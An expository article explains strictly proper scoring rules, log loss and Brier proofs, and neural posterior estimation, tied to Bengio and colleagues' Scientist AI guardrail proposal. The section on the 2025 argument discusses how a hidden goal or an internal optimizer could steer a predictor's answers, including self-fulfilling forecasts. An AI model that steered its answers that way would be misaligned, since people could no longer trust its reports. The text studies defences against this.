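# Strictly proper training objectives and the uniqueness of the Bayesian optimum

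## What does it mean to say that training has one correct answer?

Training a machine learning system means adjusting its numerical parameters to minimize a measure of error, called the objective or loss. Under many objectives, systems that give quite different answers can reach the same lowest loss. Under others, only one set of answers reaches it, and for some of these, those answers are the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, known as the Bayesian posterior. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues base a safety argument on this fact. They argue that an AI trained on such an objective has no freedom in its answers, so a hidden goal could not influence them.

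The argument belongs to a proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It combines a world model, which generates theories to account for observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It would first be used to check the actions that other AI systems propose and block those too likely to cause harm. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had promised up to CAD 300 million. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check*.

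### Prior, posterior and prediction

A predictor Q takes a query and returns a probability. A query has two parts, a condition x and a statement y, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor assigns to y assuming x holds. In the query "Given that the grass is wet, did it rain last night?", x is "the grass is wet" and y is "it rained last night."

Suppose that it rains on one night in four. After a rainy night the lawn is wet 90% of the time. After a dry night it is wet 10% of the time, because of dew or a sprinkler. There are then two hypotheses, rain and no rain, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 before anyone looks outside. These starting probabilities are the prior. In the morning the lawn turns out to be wet. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true:

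- rain: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- no rain: 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075

The two products add up to 0.3. Dividing each by 0.3 makes them sum to one and gives the posterior, 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for no rain.

Most questions are about something other than the hypotheses. Suppose the bus runs late on 40% of mornings after rain and on 10% of other mornings, and that once we know whether it rained, the state of the lawn doesn't change these probabilities. The probability of a late bus, called the posterior predictive, is then the average of the two rates weighted by the posterior: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325. The same calculation with the prior, before we looked at the lawn, gave 0.175.

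Anyone who accepts this prior, these likelihoods and this observation must arrive at 0.325. The query has one correct answer only in this limited sense. Someone who started by thinking rain as likely as not would get 0.37 and be equally correct. The answer also doesn't have to match what happened overnight, since the sprinkler may have been on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes P_n, the posterior after n observations, from P*, the true and unknown probabilities. P_n can be wrong if the data are scarce or the prior is bad. The paper calls a predictor honest if it approximates P_n and does not adjust its answers to bring about some effect.

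In Scientist AI, the hypotheses are whole theories of how the world works, and the prior favours short ones: each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. The posterior predictive averages over all of them. This average takes one line of arithmetic with two hypotheses, but nobody can compute it over every theory. Even Bengio and colleagues' wet lawn example becomes unmanageable once snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of them count as possible causes. They therefore propose training a neural network to approximate the result. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each new query then takes little compute.

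### One minimum or many

An objective J assigns a number to every possible predictor. A global minimizer is any predictor for which that number is lowest, and there may be one or many. For the bus query alone, if J is the squared difference between Q and 0.325, only the answer 0.325 brings it to zero. If J is instead a fixed penalty for landing on the wrong side of one half, every answer below one half brings it to zero, including 0.02, 0.325 and 0.49.

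The squared difference is a toy example, because writing it down requires already knowing the value 0.325, and then there is no need to train a predictor. A useful objective must have its minimum at the posterior without containing the posterior in its formula. The theory of scoring rules explains how this is possible.

Their 2026 paper turns uniqueness into a formal requirement. Bengio and colleagues ask for an objective such that

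J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P_n.

Two predictors count as the same here only if they agree on every query in a fixed family, so a predictor that deviates on even one query has a loss above zero. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the objective as "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor".

Ordinary training often has more than one correct answer. Two theories might fit the data equally well and have equal priors, but one implies that a certain action will cause harm and the other that it is harmless. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, selects a theory that makes the observed data as probable as possible, and both theories meet that standard. A system trained this way may put the probability of harm near one or near zero, depending on chance details of the training run. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.5.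 Bengio and colleagues give a case of this kind as a reason to prefer Bayesian training for safety, since being overconfident that an action is harmless could be a serious mistake.

### Answers, parameters and algorithms

So far, "unique" has described a table of answers that lists one probability for each query. A trained network also has parameters, and it runs some algorithm to get from the query to the probability. The table can be unique even if the parameters and the algorithm are not.

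Suppose the task is to add whole numbers and the objective is the number of wrong sums. Exactly one table of sums has no errors, but different programs can produce it. One program adds column by column and carries. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and goes on to the tens. Another starts at 47 and counts up by one, 38 times. Both return 85, and both give the correct sum for every other pair of numbers. Both therefore have zero loss, so the objective does not favor either program, although their steps have almost nothing in common.

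Parameters have slack of their own. Consider a very small network that adds a and b by computing

r × (p × a) + s × (q × b),

where p, q, r and s are its parameters. It gives the right sum for every a and b whenever r × p = 1 and s × q = 1. Setting all four to 1 works. So does p = 2 with r = ½, or p = 10 with r = 0.1, and so on without end. Large networks have a great deal more of this slack. Exchanging two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes which parameter sits where and leaves every output as it was.

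For a fixed network design, the parameters determine the algorithm, and the algorithm determines the answers, but these inferences don't work in reverse. For example, someone who has checked every sum an addition program produces still cannot tell whether it adds by carrying digits or by counting. The program might also compute digits of π and discard them without affecting any of the sums.

The formal requirement of 2026 applies to the table of answers. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as a function that assigns a number to each query, so two networks with different weights but identical answers are the same Predictor. They similarly observe about theories that many different programs can implement the same causal model, and that it can be hard to recognise when two of them are equivalent. They address the weights separately, in their discussion of objections, where they list a remaining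 concern that an optimizer inside the network could steer safety-critical answers.

### The argument of 2025

The safety argument starts from an old worry about "oracle" AIs, systems that only answer questions. An oracle takes no actions itself, but its users act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do). They think an AI needs all three to create a risk that humans lose control, and that Scientist AI should have as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. The uniqueness of the optimum matters mainly for affordances, because if the system can output only probabilities, and each query has only one correct probability, the system has no choice over its answers.

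Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People act on a predictor's answers, so those answers can change the world.
2. Giving answers is the only way in which the predictor can change the world.
3. If several different answers to a query all reach the lowest loss, a process hidden in the system could pick among them for the sake of their effects, at no cost in training.
4. If only one answer reaches the lowest loss, picking any other answer has a cost in training.
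5. The Bayesian objective has exactly one global minimizer, understood as a set of answers: the posterior probability for every query whose condition is possible (an impossible condition leaves the answer undefined).
6. Training brings the system's answers to this minimizer, or close to it.

Conclusion: the system's answers leave a hidden process no room, or very little, to steer events.

A bank run shows why premise 3 matters. Suppose a system is asked whether a certain bank will fail this month, and the public will see its forecast. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it announces 60%, many of them withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 60%. Either forecast is accurate once published. A system that can give either one without penalty effectively chooses how likely the bank is to fail, so any preference it had about banks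 could affect the outcome.

Bengio and colleagues propose to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts of this kind by rewording the query. One can ask how likely the bank is to fail if someone deletes the answer before anybody reads it, and that question again has a single answer. In the 2026 paper, they generalize this by treating a published forecast as an intervention, a value set from outside, so that "how likely is failure if the system announces 60%?" becomes a query like any other. The choice between two self-consistent forecasts remains, but they move it out of the predictor and into separate code that people can audit.

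The 2025 paper's short passage on uniqueness contains premises 3 and 5 nearly as stated above and implies premise 4. The other premises come from nearby parts of the paper: premise 1 from its discussion of oracles, premise 2 from its account of agency, and premise 6 from its claim that the network's answers converge on the correct probabilities as computing power grows. The paper also contains the conclusion, in a stronger and a weaker form. Bengio and colleagues write that, at the exact optimum, uniqueness rules out any alternative response, including one meant to influence the world. For a system that people could build, they claim only that the unique solution "reduces the chance of unintended agentic behavior".

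The difference between the two versions comes from premise 6. As the paper acknowledges, a network with finite training will not reach the optimum exactly, so its answers will contain errors. The paper proposes estimating the size of those errors and having the guardrail reject actions more readily where the estimate is poor. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper also concerns predictors that have not reached the minimum. Other parts of the 2025 design address hidden goals in different ways. The training objective involves no feedback from the real world, the system keeps no memory between queries, and the prior penalises theories for the extra length that a concealed agenda would add.

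## Why does a strictly proper scoring rule reward only the true probabilities?

The theory of scoring rules began in weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". Under many grading formulas, a forecaster could improve his grade by stating a probability he didn't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a formula that gave forecasters no reason to do it.

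A scoring rule takes a reported distribution q and the outcome i that occurred, and returns a loss S(q, i). The true probabilities p do not appear in it. They matter only because they determine how often each outcome occurs, and so what loss a report receives on average:

S(q; p) = Σ p_i S(q, i), summing over the possible outcomes.

The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≤ S(q; p) for every p and q, so no report has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p.

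The true probabilities are an optimal report under any proper scoring rule, but they are guaranteed to be the only optimal report if the rule is strictly proper. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant score is proper, since every report does equally well. A less trivial example is the zero-one rule, which checks only whether the outcome with the highest reported probability occurred. If rain has probability 0.7, forecasters who report 0.51 and 0.99 both have an expected loss of 0.3.

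The meaning of "true" depends on the setting. In forecasting, p stands for the forecaster's own belief, which may differ from a colleague's, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. In training, p is the distribution the examples are drawn from, and a strictly proper rule favours it even if it is a poor guide to the world.

### A 70% chance of rain

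Suppose that rain has probability 0.7 and a forecaster reports q. Three possible rules are:

- absolute error: 1 − q if it rains, q if it stays dry
- Brier loss: (1 − q)² if it rains, q² if it stays dry
- log loss: −ln q if it rains, −ln(1 − q) if it stays dry

Log loss with natural logarithms has the nat as its unit. The expected losses are as follows.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier loss | Log loss (nats) |
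|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If the probability of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster reports q, the expected error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls until q reaches 1. Raising q reduces the error on a rainy day by as much as it increases the error on a dry one, and rainy days are more common. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected error by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

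Under the Brier loss, a small increase in q lowers the expected loss from rainy days at the rate 0.7 × 2(1 − q) and raises the expected loss from dry days at the rate 0.3 × 2q. As q rises, the first rate falls and the second grows, so they are equal only at q = 0.7. For log loss, the rates are 0.7/q and 0.3/(1 − q), which are also equal only at q = 0.7.

### The proof for log loss

For any number of outcomes, the expected log loss of reporting q when p is true splits into two parts:

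−Σ p_i ln q_i = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, written H(p), which is the expected loss of a truthful report. The second is the KL divergence from p to q, written KL(p‖q), and it is the only part that depends on the report. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and reporting 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.154.

It remains to show that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the graph of the logarithm bends downwards, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, with equality only if all the numbers averaged are the same. Summing over the outcomes with p_i > 0,

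−KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(q_i / p_i) ≤ ln Σ p_i (q_i / p_i) = ln Σ q_i ≤ ln 1 = 0.

So KL(p‖q) ≥ 0. It equals zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Equality in the first means the ratio q_i / p_i is the same for all these outcomes, and equality in the second means their q_i add up to 1. Since their p_i also add up to 1, the common ratio is 1, and q is the same distribution as p.

### The proof for the Brier score

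For a yes-or-no event with probability p, multiplying out the expected Brier loss gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Again, the first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q = p. Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected loss. With more outcomes, the usual formula sums the squared errors for each outcome, and the extra loss becomes Σ (q_i − p_i)².

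Brier's original formula counts rain and no rain as separate outcomes, which doubles all these numbers. He illustrated it with ten forecasts for days on which it rained three times. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is twice (0.3 − 0.2)². The actual forecasts scored 0.19, because they gave rain a higher probability on the days when it rained. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

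### Every strictly proper rule comes from a curve

Both proofs split the expected loss into an unavoidable part and a penalty that is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. The same split exists for every strictly proper rule, and for a yes-or-no event a graph shows why.

If we plot expected loss against the true probability p, each fixed report q gives a straight line from S(q, 0), its loss if the event doesn't happen, at p = 0 to S(q, 1), its loss if the event happens, at p = 1. Under a proper rule, the lowest of these lines at any point p is the one for the report p, so the lower edge of all the lines is the curve H(p) = S(p; p). A lower edge made of straight lines can bend downwards but never upwards, so H is concave. If H has no straight stretches, each line touches it at a single point, and the best report is unique. Under the zero-one rule, H(p) = min(p, 1 − p),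 which consists of two straight stretches. All the reports on the same side of one half share a line, so they have the same expected loss.

The construction also runs in the other direction. Take any smooth, strictly concave curve H, draw its tangent at q, and read off the heights at the two ends:

S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

The resulting rule is strictly proper because the tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at q. For the Brier loss, the curve is H(p) = p(1 − p). At q = 0.9 its height is 0.09 and its slope is −0.8, so the tangent has height 0.81 at p = 0 and 0.01 at p = 1, which are the Brier losses on a dry day and a rainy day. At p = 0.7 the tangent has height 0.25 and the curve has height 0.21, and the difference is the 0.04 found earlier.

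Mathematicians usually state the result with the curve turned upside down, as G = −H, which is strictly convex. The gap is then

d(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q),

the Bregman divergence of G. It is the squared difference for the Brier loss and the KL divergence for log loss. It need not be symmetric. Under log loss, reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 costs 0.154 nats, while reporting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 costs 0.116. With more than two outcomes, planes replace the lines and the argument stays the same.

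John McCarthy published the general result in 1956 without a proof. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that he had wanted to know how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities. Hendrickson and Buehler proved the result in full in 1971, and Leonard Savage published his own account of the finite case the same year. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a simpler and more general version, which covers continuous quantities as well as lists of outcomes.

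There are infinitely many strictly proper rules because there are infinitely many strictly concave curves. The best report is the same under all of them, but they can rank the other reports differently. If the probability of rain is 0.7, the expected Brier loss is lower for a report of 0.88 than for one of 0.5, because 0.88 is closer to 0.7. The expected log loss is lower for 0.5, at 0.693 nats against 0.726. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that such differences in ranking persist even with unlimited data. The choice of rule therefore affects which errors remain in a network that stops short of the optimum.

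### What is special about log loss

Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the first occurs. The reports (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both receive a log loss of 0.511. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on how the remaining 0.4 is divided between the other two outcomes.

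With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only local strictly proper rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants. To see this for smooth rules, let g(q_i) be the loss when outcome i occurs and the report gave it probability q_i. At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. If the best report is always the true distribution p, then p_i g′(p_i) must be the same for every outcome i. Because a third outcome can take up the remaining probability, x g′(x) must be the same for every x between 0 and 1, and only a logarithm has that property. With two outcomes, the condition compares x only with 1 − x, and many other functions satisfy it, including the Brier loss. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill and proves it without assuming smoothness.

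Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they place at or very near the true value. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 19 seems better than one concentrated on 5, but a local rule doesn't reward it for being closer. Locality has a practical advantage in machine learning because computing the loss on an example requires only one probability from the predictor, however many outcomes were possible.

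Log loss also becomes infinite when an event assigned probability zero occurs, so reporting zero is never optimal unless the event really has probability zero. The Brier loss for the same mistake on a yes-or-no question is only 1. Infinite losses are awkward in practice, so in 1971 the decision scientist Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when he computed the penalty, according to Decision Science News. Log loss with this kind of limit, called clipped log loss, is still in use. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites a recent system that trains a language model's confidence scores with it.

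A floor of this kind makes the rule improper for rare events. For an event with probability 0.002, reporting 0.002 gives an expected log loss of about 0.0144 nats. With Winkler's floor, reporting zero gives 0.002 × 6.91, or about 0.0138 nats, which is lower. Zero is the best report for any event with a probability below roughly 0.0027. This would be a serious defect in a system meant to warn of unlikely disasters.

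### Conditions on the result

A scoring rule is strictly proper relative to a class of distributions. For example, a rule might score temperature forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast's mean and the actual temperature. If every permitted forecast is a bell curve of the same width, the mean identifies the forecast, and the rule is strictly proper. If forecasters may also choose the width, all forecasts with the right mean get the same score, even those that are far too confident. For a finite list of outcomes, the Brier score and log loss are strictly proper without any such restriction.

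The expected loss of the true report must also be finite. A distribution over infinitely many outcomes can have infinite entropy, and then the truth and many false reports all have infinite expected log loss. Gneiting and Raftery rule this out by requiring a truthful report to have a finite expected loss, though a false one may have an infinite expected loss. The problem never arises for yes-or-no questions, because their entropy is at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

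A predictor answers many queries, each with its own condition x. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a strictly proper score, averaged over the conditions that come up, is minimized exactly when the report matches the true conditional distribution for each x, except perhaps on a set of conditions with total probability zero. The average therefore does not constrain answers to queries that never come up.

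All of these proofs hold p fixed while q varies, so they fail if the report changes the probability of the outcome, as the forecast about the bank did. They can also fail, less obviously, if the reporter chooses which event the report is about. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. Their reward was one point for a correct answer, minus a scoring-rule loss on the stated confidence.

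With log loss as the penalty, this reward can favour wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence earns 0. With the Brier loss, an answer that has probability p of being right, given with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most. Damani and colleagues proved that bounded proper rules can work as the penalty, and used the Brier loss. They tested their model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

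### The report and the reporter

The theorem ranks reports by expected loss, but whether a reporter gives the best one depends on the reporter's goals. Border explicitly makes the usual assumption that the expert cares only about the expected score. An umbrella seller who knows that the chance of rain is 0.7 might still announce 0.9 to sell more umbrellas, accepting an extra 0.154 nats of expected loss.

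Near the true probability, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so announcing 0.71 instead of 0.70 adds only about 0.00024 nats. A predictor can therefore come close to the minimum loss while making many small errors, and the loss alone is not enough to tell whether those errors are random or all in one direction. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues treat how dangerous predictors are at a given level of loss as a separate question from how low the loss is.

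Even at its minimum, the loss does not depend on how the reported probabilities were produced. A forecaster who simulates the atmosphere and another who copies the first one's forecast have the same loss.

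## How does log loss on simulated examples recover the exact Bayesian posterior?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best report is the distribution that the examples come from. Training a network to give posterior probabilities therefore requires examples in which, for any given evidence, each answer occurs in proportion to its posterior probability. A simulation can produce such examples even if nobody can calculate the posterior.

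This requires a prior from which one can draw hypotheses, and a simulator, a program that takes a hypothesis θ and generates random data x of the kind we would expect if θ were true. In a model of an epidemic, θ might be the infection rate and x the number of cases each week. Statisticians call θ the simulator's parameter, but it has nothing to do with the network's own parameters, its weights. Training repeats four steps:

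1. Draw a hypothesis θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ to generate data x.
3. Give the network x, but not θ, and have it return a distribution q(θ | x) over the hypotheses.
4. Charge the log loss −ln q(θ | x) for the θ from step 1, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

### Two coins

Take a fair coin and a biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The simulation picks one of them with equal probability and flips it twice. The network receives the two flips and returns q, its probability that the coin was the biased one. On average, 10,000 simulations come out like this:

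| Flips | Fair coin | Biased coin | Total | Share from the biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1,250 | 3,200 | 4,450 | 0.719 |
| One head, one tail | 2,500 | 1,600 | 4,100 | 0.390 |
| Two tails | 1,250 | 200 | 1,450 | 0.138 |

The network receives the same input in all 4,450 cases with two heads, so it gives the same answer in all of them. Its total loss on these cases is

−3,200 ln q − 1,250 ln(1 − q),

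which is lowest where 3,200/q = 1,250/(1 − q), at q = 3,200/4,450 = 0.719. Bayes' rule gives the same number: 0.5 × 0.64 divided by (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.25). No training example contains the number 0.719. Each one contains only two flips and the name of a coin, and the posterior appears as a frequency across thousands of them.

### The derivation

The expected loss over all simulated pairs is

L(q) = Σ p(θ) p(x | θ) × [−ln q(θ | x)], summing over every θ and x.

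The product p(θ) p(x | θ) is the probability that the simulation draws θ and then generates x. It equals p(x) p(θ | x), where p(x) is the overall probability of the data and p(θ | x) is the posterior. Replacing the first product with the second and collecting the terms that share the same x gives

L(q) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_θ p(θ | x) × [−ln q(θ | x)].

For each x, the inner sum is the expected log loss of reporting q when the posterior is the true distribution. Like any expected log loss, it splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, so

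L(q) = Σ_x p(x) H(p(· | x)) + Σ_x p(x) KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)).

The first sum is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about θ that remains after seeing the data, and it doesn't depend on the network. The second sum is the average divergence from the true posterior to the network's answer, and it is zero only if the two agree for every x that the simulation can generate. If x is continuous, integrals replace the sums, and the two can disagree only on a set of x values with total probability zero.

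With the two coins, the conditional entropy is 0.597 nats. A network that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693. A network that output 0.8 instead of 0.719 after two heads, and was otherwise exact, would have a loss of 0.605.

The posterior appears in this derivation but not in the training program. The program also never computes p(x), the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule, which is a sum over every hypothesis and usually makes exact inference impossible. Nor does it have to evaluate the likelihood p(x | θ), since running the simulator is enough.

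But the conditional entropy is usually unknown too, so someone who sees training level off at 0.605 can't tell from the loss alone whether the last 0.008 was avoidable. The loss can still rank two networks, because the conditional entropy is the same for both.

The average also gives little weight to data that the simulation rarely generates. Suppose the simulation flips the chosen coin ten times instead of twice. Ten tails come up about once in 2,000 simulations, and the posterior probability of the biased coin is then about 0.0001. A network that answers 0.5 in this case is badly wrong, but the mistake adds only about 0.0003 nats to its average loss.

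### Neural posterior estimation

Scientists in fields such as ecology and cosmology often have a simulator but no formula for the likelihood. An older technique, approximate Bayesian computation, draws many values of θ and keeps those whose simulated data fall within a distance ε of the real data. These follow the exact posterior only as ε shrinks to zero, when almost no simulations are close enough to keep. In *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, Papamakarios and Murray (2016) instead trained a network with log loss, a method now known as neural posterior estimation. Their network takes x and returns the centres, widths and relative sizes of several bell curves whose sum is the estimated posterior.

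The first test was a toy problem whose posterior has a formula. After training on 10,000 simulations from the prior, the network approximated the posterior well for a wide range of possible data. Training one network for many datasets in this way is called amortized inference.

A scientist with only one real dataset may find this wasteful, since most simulations look nothing like it. Papamakarios and Murray therefore also drew θ from a proposal, a distribution concentrated on values that seemed plausible after earlier rounds of training. On the toy problem, this method took 1,800 simulations and was accurate only near the real data. On a linear regression with a known posterior, it needed less than a tenth of the simulations and was more accurate.

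However, drawing from a proposal moves the minimum. If θ comes from a distribution r(θ) instead of the prior p(θ), the best answer is proportional to

[r(θ) / p(θ)] × p(θ | x),

which is the posterior of someone whose prior was r. Suppose the coin simulation picks the biased coin nine times in ten. Of 10,000 simulations, 5,760 then show two heads from the biased coin and 250 show two heads from the fair one, so the best answer is 0.958 instead of 0.719. The loss gives no warning, because 0.958 is correct for the examples the network received. In this kind of training, the prior that counts is the one that generated the examples, whatever prior the designers had in mind.

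Papamakarios and Murray correct for this after training by multiplying the network's output by p(θ)/r(θ) and rescaling. The correction fails if the network returns a bell curve wider than the proposal's, because dividing a bell curve by a narrower one gives a function that grows without limit. They report that this rarely happened.

Another method uses the same ratio during training to weight each example's loss. In the coin example, the weight is 5/9 for the biased coin and 5 for the fair one, which turns 5,760 and 250 back into 3,200 and 1,250. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2019) notes that such weights can make training very noisy, and so slow or inaccurate. *On Contrastive Learning for Likelihood-free Inference* (2020) describes the 2019 paper's solution as rewriting the objective so that minimizing it leads directly to the true posterior.

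*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses a more recent option, which is to truncate the prior. After a first round, the method discards the values of θ that look implausible for the real data and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The ratio r(θ)/p(θ) is then constant over the remaining values, so the posterior for the real data stays almost the same, provided the first round didn't discard anything important.

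### Prior-data fitted networks

Often we want to predict what will happen next, and the hypothesis matters only as a means of doing so. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained networks to make such predictions directly. They draw a θ from the prior, generate a dataset from it, and hide one value. The network receives the rest of the dataset and returns a distribution for the hidden value, and the log loss depends on the probability it gave to that value. They call the trained network a prior-data fitted network.

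The same derivation applies with the hidden value in place of θ, so the minimizer is the posterior predictive. In the coin example, the simulation would make three flips and hide the third. Of the 4,450 cases that start with two heads, the third flip is heads in 2,560 from the biased coin and 625 from the fair one, so the best prediction is 3,185/4,450 = 0.716. Bayes' rule gives the same result by weighting each coin's rate of heads by its posterior probability: 0.719 × 0.8 + 0.281 × 0.5. The network doesn't need to identify the coin, because the training examples already mix the two coins in the right proportions.

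Müller and colleagues prove that a network that minimizes the expected log loss gives the exact posterior predictive if some setting of its weights can produce it. Papamakarios and Murray's proof has a similar condition. If no setting can, minimizing the loss gives the closest approximation the network can represent, measured by average KL divergence.

The first test used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which the exact prediction has a formula. The network's means and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss approached that of the exact prediction as the number of simulated training datasets grew. The next test made properties such as the smoothness of the curves uncertain, so the exact prediction no longer had a formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than either.

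### How close trained networks come

Recent experiments measure the remaining distance more precisely. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small transformer, with about 117,000 weights, on sequences of coin flips. For each sequence, the simulation set the probability of heads to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, and the network had to predict every next flip. On 4,096 new sequences, its total loss over 256 predictions exceeded that of the exact Bayesian predictor by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. (A bit is 0.693 nats.)

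They trained a second network on coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and tested both networks on coins with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits. The networks had therefore learned the two priors almost exactly from the examples alone.

Harder problems needed larger networks. In one, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor had a log loss 0.038 bits per prediction higher than a predictor with complete information about the source. The excess for two-layer transformers was 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two training runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that made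 no use of the pairs. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040 in both runs. The objective had the same unique minimizer for both network sizes, but only the larger networks came close to it.

Feder and Urbanke also tested a transformer on data that broke the assumptions behind its training. They trained it on 64 symbols with a fixed code for the pairs, then scrambled the symbols. Even after 1,024 symbols, an exact Bayesian predictor that kept the original prior lost 2.299 bits more per prediction than one that knew the source, and the transformer lost 2.309 bits more. A network that closely matches the posterior also reproduces the errors caused by a wrong prior.

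Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared a network's full predicted distributions with the exact posterior instead of comparing losses. In one task, a random code paired each of 20 inputs with a different output, and the network had to predict the output for a new input after seeing some of the pairs. The exact posterior gives equal probability to each unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes and training used 100,000 of them, so the network couldn't have memorized the test cases. On 2,000 new codes, the KL divergence from exact to predicted probabilities averaged 0.00082 nats. It averaged 0.00011 nats in a second task, where a system moved at random between five hidden states.

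Even when the divergence is this small, the errors in the probabilities can be larger. In the code task, the network put an average of 2.7% of its total probability on the wrong outputs. Simpler networks of similar size, without the transformer's attention mechanism, had errors orders of magnitude larger.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in networks for practical use. They generally recovered the posterior predictive very well under a realistic prior, but some errors persisted even in larger models, especially on datasets that are rare under the prior. The example of ten tails above suggests that these datasets are hard because they contribute almost nothing to the loss. Networks from separate training runs also disagreed with each other. Since they share a unique optimum, at least one of any two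 that disagree must be wrong. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped.

Exact Bayesian answers are also consistent with one another. For instance, today's probability of heads must equal the probability one expects, on average, to give after seeing the next flip. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that prior-data fitted networks are not fully consistent in practice, citing TabPFN, a widely used network for tabular data. Such a network's answers are close to the exact posterior, but they do not exactly match the posterior for any prior.

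### Calibration checks

For most scientific simulators, the exact posterior is not available for comparison, so researchers check the network's calibration instead. They repeatedly draw a new θ from the prior, simulate data from it, and find the region where the network puts 90% of its probability. About 90% of these regions should contain the θ that produced the data. If fewer do, the network is overconfident, and if more do, it is underconfident. The check works because, among simulations with the same data, θ follows the exact posterior.

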